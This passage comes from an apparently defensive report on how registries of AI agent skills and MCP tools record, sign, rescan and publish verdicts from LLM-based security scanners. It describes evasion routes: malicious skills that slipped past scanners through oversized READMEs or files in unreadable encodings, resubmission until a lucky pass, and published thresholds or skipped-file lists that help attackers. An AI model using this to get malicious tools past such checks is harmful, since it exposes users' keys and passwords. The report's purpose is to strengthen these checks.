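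An auditor also can't rely on current documentation to explain an old verdict. In July 2026, OpenClaw listed VirusTotal data and static scan signals among the inputs to ClawHub's final review. By November, its published list included neither, but it did include findings from AI-Infra-Guard.

A registry should keep the result of every scan, especially when people can request rescans. If it stores only the latest result, a pass after 19 blocks looks like any other pass. ClawHub lets owners request scans that don't replace the published verdict, and it should keep those results too.

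ClawHub's handling of user reports is a reasonable model for recording human decisions. A moderator who confirms or dismisses a report has to write a note, and OpenClaw shows fields for the moderator's identity and the time. A reviewer who overturns a scanner's verdict could fill in the same fields.

These records take little storage. The text from one full scan of the ClawHub snapshot with AI-Infra-Guard and Qwen3.6 would take about 83 gigabytes before compression, at roughly four bytes a token. Secrets are a bigger problem, since a submission may contain someone's password, which then appears in the prompt and the model's answer. Koc and colleagues redacted 387 values that looked like secrets before releasing their dataset. A registry should therefore restrict access to the raw text and publish a redacted copy.

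### Explaining a reversed verdict

This invented record covers two scans of invoice-sync, the skill that reads an access key and sends invoice totals to an accounting service. The hashes are shortened.

| Field | 4 May | 18 May |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for scan | New version | Owner's request |
| Hash of files | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Scanner and rules | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hash of prompt | a90b | a90b |
| Model returned | M, March version | M, March version |
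| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Run 1 | HIGH | MEDIUM |
| Run 2 | HIGH | No finding; script skipped after a malformed reply |
| Run 3 | MEDIUM | HIGH |
| Decision rule | HIGH blocks a run; two of three runs decide | Same |
| Verdict | Block | Pass |
| Human override | None | None |

The file hashes match, so the publisher didn't edit the skill between scans. The scanner, prompt, model name and temperature also match, so the registry recorded no changes to its own setup.

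The auditor then looks at the individual runs. Runs 1 and 2 produced the pass on 18 May, but run 2 had no usable analysis of the script. The raw outputs show that all the HIGH findings were about the script. Without run 2, the vote is one to one, so the registry should have repeated that run before issuing a verdict.

Three of the five complete runs gave a HIGH finding. If the skill's true rate of HIGH findings is 60%, a complete three-run vote would pass it about 35% of the time, so repeating the scan could easily have reversed the verdict even if the scan worked correctly.

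Because the scanner can't settle the case reliably, a human reviewer reads the evidence. According to the HIGH findings, the script sends an access key to an outside address. The reviewer sees from the code that the address belongs to the accounting service named in SKILL.md, and that the service needs the key to sign the user in. The reviewer passes the skill and adds this explanation as a new entry, leaving the faulty scan in the record.

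If the registry had kept only the verdicts, the owner's request would have seemed to correct a mistake. The next routine scan could have blocked the skill again, and nobody would have known why.

### Why an incomplete scan is not a pass

SkillSpector 2.9.3 would mark a scan like the faulty one on 18 May as degraded, but it would still have no findings for the part it skipped, which NVIDIA lists as a known limitation. A registry that saves only the score or recommendation loses the degraded warning.

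A scanner that hasn't read a file has no evidence that the file is safe, and attackers can exploit this by making files hard to read. Yang and colleagues found that SkillSpector and skillscan-security both missed a malicious skill called omnicogg because its README exceeded their size limits. ClawHub's rule engine missed the same skill because it skipped the files containing the attack, which weren't valid text in the encoding it expects.

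A registry can miss malicious skills if it records failed scans as passes. In the same tests, skillscan-security failed to finish scanning 53 skills, and the published counts imply that all 53 were malicious. It caught 85.1% of the malicious skills it finished scanning, but a registry that stored the errors as passes would have blocked only 80.0% of all the malicious skills.

Treating every gap in inspection as a sign of malice is also wrong. skill-scanner has a rule that rates poor coverage as HIGH, which blocks the skill. Yang and colleagues used a language model to examine findings from skill-scanner's false blocks, and 9% of those findings were about content the scanner couldn't analyse properly. For skill-vetter, the figure was 15%. They recommend treating such gaps as uncertainty.

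A registry therefore needs a separate status for incomplete scans. Some incomplete scans can still justify a block, depending on the scanner's decision rule. In skill-scanner, nothing can cancel a HIGH finding, so one such finding justifies a block even if the rest of the scan failed. In SkillSpector, the second model pass can discard a finding, so a scan missing that pass can't justify either blocking or approving the tool.

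ClawHub labels audits without a result Pending or Error. Its publishing system also distinguishes a required check that couldn't finish from one that lacks supporting evidence. According to OpenClaw, the system can keep the upload and try again, so the publisher doesn't have to submit a new version. For now, ClawHub also refuses skills that contain compiled Python files, because AI-Infra-Guard can't inspect them.

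An answer in the right format doesn't prove that the model read the files. ClawHub's final reviewer must return a receipt with the path and hash of a file it inspected, plus a random challenge value created for that scan. OpenClaw says the system rejects missing or inconsistent receipts. A valid receipt is good evidence that the reviewer opened the file, but not that it understood it.

The status has to stay with the result when one program passes it to another. In a sample response from June 2026, OpenClaw shows a skill with the decision "pass" and empty entries for VirusTotal and SkillSpector. The sample may be only a template, but a program that received a real response like it couldn't tell whether those scanners had failed, had never run or had nothing to report.

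### What a signed verdict proves

A registry can sign a verdict so that other programs can check where it came from. One suitable format comes from in-toto, an open framework for signed statements about software. Each statement identifies its subject by hash and contains a claim about it. The claim can take almost any form, as long as the statement specifies the claim's type.

SLSA, a set of standards for building and distributing software securely, defines one such claim, the verification summary. It names the verifier, the time, the policy applied and the result, and it can identify the evidence by hash. For invoice-sync, the subject would be the skill's files, the verifier the registry, the policy the decision rule, and the evidence the full audit record. The result can only be "passed" or "failed", so a registry should either issue no summary for an incomplete scan or define its own claim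 type with a third result.

The signature proves that someone with the registry's key issued this verdict on these exact files and that nobody has altered it since, but the verdict can still be wrong. If the registry had signed the pass of 18 May, the signature would have been valid even though one of the deciding runs had skipped the script.

The registry's record also doesn't prove that the model it names produced the verdict. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes ways to test this. If the weights are open, an auditor can run the stored answer back through the model and check whether the model would plausibly have chosen each token. This check allows for small numerical differences, and it is faster than generating the answer again because the model can process all the tokens together.

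Closed services are harder to check. Outside tests can show that a service's answers resemble those of the named model overall, but not which model wrote a particular answer. Cryptographic proofs could show this, but Rinberg and colleagues cite proving times of hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models of the Llama 2 generation. At 100 seconds a token, proving a 1,000-token answer would take more than a day.

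Readers also can't tell from a valid signature whether the registry withheld other verdicts. A public log that the registry can add to but not edit would help. If the registry logs a hash of each record as soon as a scan ends, it can't change the record later without an auditor noticing. To find scans that were never logged, auditors would also need to compare the log with the registry's job list or the model provider's bills.

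For tools served over MCP, a registry can sign a hash of each tool's name, description and input schema. An agent can recalculate that hash each time it connects and refuse a changed description. The program that runs the tool may still change without affecting the hash.

### What registries publish

ClawHub publishes a status and scanner details for each version, but not a complete audit record. Owners and staff can download fuller reports, and OpenClaw says reports from requested scans expire after a retention period. Only administrators can list a version's past scan jobs. Koc and colleagues show signing as the last step in ClawHub's verification process but mark it as proposed.

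Some of ClawHub's public pages also now include less information about the scan itself. ClawHub's *clawnedhub* (2026), a result from February, shows the verdict, its date and time, a confidence level and the model, gpt-5-mini. The LLM Tester page, in a newer layout, has much more detail about the findings but doesn't show the model, scanner version or scan time. An outsider can reread that evidence and run a similar scan with the public ClawScan configuration, but can't repeat the original scan from the page alone.

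Audit pages on skills.sh can contain evidence for a person to read, as the Socket example did. But an outsider can't replay the scans, because the scanning companies keep the analysis on their own servers.

When the official MCP registry opened in preview in September 2025, it listed information about servers and where to get them, and left security scanning to package registries and to the directories that reuse its listings. Under that arrangement, a directory that adds a verdict also has to keep a record of the scan, including a copy of the tool descriptions it scanned.

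### When to scan a listed tool again

| Policy | What it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Never rescan | Nothing after listing | A malicious tool that passed by luck stays listed |
| Rescan on each model change | Attacks that the new model recognises | Many verdicts may change at once |
| Rescan on a schedule | Lucky passes and unannounced changes | False blocks add up |
| Rescan on a new threat report | Known attacks and their copies | Misses attacks that nobody has reported |

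Scheduled rescans can catch malicious tools that attackers got listed by resubmitting them until they passed. A malicious tool that passes 60% of scans needs only one pass to get listed, but it has to pass every rescan to stay listed, and it has a 78% chance of failing at least one of the next three. Repeating the same scan won't catch a tool that always passes it.

Repeated scans also make it more likely that an honest publisher's tool will be wrongly blocked. If a benign tool passes 99% of scans, it has an 11% chance of at least one block in a year of monthly rescans, and a 41% chance with weekly ones. A block on a rescan should therefore trigger more scans or a human review before the registry removes the tool. Meanwhile, the registry can show a warning, or pause new installations if the finding is severe.

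A model change is a better reason for a full rescan, because the new model may detect attacks that the old one always missed. ClawHub probably ran a full rescan when it switched from gpt-5-mini to GPT-5.5. By 31 May 2026, GPT-5.5 had issued 99.6% of the verdicts in the snapshot that Koc and colleagues studied. The other 0.4%, about 270 skills, still had verdicts from older models.

The registry should run the drift test first to estimate how many verdicts will change. It can then start rescanning with widely installed tools and those whose recorded scores were close to the threshold. At the prices Yang and colleagues used, scanning the whole ClawHub snapshot would cost about $10,900 with SkillSpector and GPT-5.4, and about $37,300 with AI-Infra-Guard.

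Threat reports need a faster response but usually fewer scans. If someone confirms that a skill is malicious, the registry can look up its file hashes and find every identical copy in minutes, without calling a model. It can then use a new fixed rule to search for edited copies, and only the matches need a full scan. This works only if the registry has kept the hashes and files of old versions, including those it no longer lists.

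Scheduled checks are most useful where something can change without notice. A provider may alter a hosted model, or the owner of an MCP server may rewrite a tool's description without publishing a new version. For skills with fixed files, infrequent scans are probably enough if the registry also responds to model changes and threat reports. MCP descriptions need frequent hash checks, with a new scan only when the hash changes.

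Rescans also have to cover the versions people use. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub's bulk rescan for plugins, which are code add-ons for OpenClaw, includes only the latest active releases. A user who hasn't updated may be running an older release that the rescan leaves out.

### Expiry and notice to users

Expiry dates keep an old pass from looking like a recent one. After a set period, or once the registry stops trusting the scanner version that produced a verdict, the label can change to "needs a new scan". The registry shouldn't block a tool just because its verdict has expired, since the publisher has done nothing wrong and the registry itself may be late to rescan.

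The period between scans has to fit the registry's scanning capacity. Renewing every verdict in the ClawHub snapshot within 30 days would take about 2,250 scans a day, while renewing them within 90 days would take about 750. A single queue running skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 handles roughly 1,250 a day, so it could keep to the 90-day period with some capacity left for new submissions.

A registry that reuses a verdict should show the time of the original scan, so that an old result doesn't look current. *Submit a Skill Scan*, the documentation for Enkrypt AI's commercial scanner, says that the service can return an earlier result if a request names exactly the same version of the code. The service marks that result as cached, and the customer can force a new scan.

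Users who have already installed a tool need to hear about a serious change in its verdict. ClawHub's documentation from June 2026 describes a service that lets a program send up to 100 installed skill versions and receive their current verdicts, with the time of each check. A program that never requests these verdicts will miss a change from pass to block. OpenClaw gives its own control panel as an example of a program that could use the service.

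When a tool is confirmed malicious, the registry should contact affected users directly if it can. The notice should list the version, what the tool could access and which passwords or keys to replace, since removing the tool doesn't undo the theft of a key. OpenClaw describes emails that notify publishers when a scan has rated their version malicious, and users who installed that version need a warning at least as much.

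Notifying users of rescan results without confirming them first would produce so many false alarms that many people would start to ignore the warnings. Suppose a user has 20 benign tools, and each has an independent 1% chance of being falsely blocked at a monthly rescan. The user would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm in any given month and a 91% chance over a year.

Programs also need to check which version a verdict covers. When a program asks ClawHub about an older version, the moderation status it gets back may come from the latest one. OpenClaw provides a field that shows whether the two versions match. A program that ignores that field could clear an old malicious version because the latest one is clean.

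When a user's program asks the registry about installed tools, it reveals what the user has on their computer. A downloadable list of hashes of malicious versions would avoid this, because the program could check the tools locally. The list would need frequent updates, and it would need an expiry date so that an attacker couldn't block the updates and leave the program relying on an old copy.

### Openness to auditors and help to attackers

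A detailed record can also help an attacker. If it gives a tool's score as 48 and the blocking threshold as 51, the attacker can see how close the tool is to being blocked. A list of skipped files shows where to hide an attack, and exact prompts and model versions help the attacker make a more accurate private copy of the scanner.

When a scanner's configuration and prompt are already public, as ClawHub's are, hiding the model's name on an audit page does little to stop a determined attacker. It also makes it harder for an ordinary publisher to find out why a verdict changed. There is more reason to keep private rules and unpublished threat data secret, because releasing them could help attackers avoid checks that they can't currently test against in advance.

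The registry can publish the file hashes, verdict, time, scanner version, model and completeness of each scan. Owners also need the findings and the code behind them so that they can fix or contest a block. Independent auditors need the full prompts, raw outputs and private rules, under an agreement not to release them while they are still in use. A registry that picks only friendly auditors won't convince many people.

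Handling incomplete scans better also makes it safer for a registry to publish its scanner's limits. If the scanner skips files over a certain size and the registry passes the skill anyway, attackers can use a published limit to get through. If the registry instead holds every such skill until someone has inspected the skipped files, attackers gain much less from knowing the limit, and honest publishers can keep their files under it.
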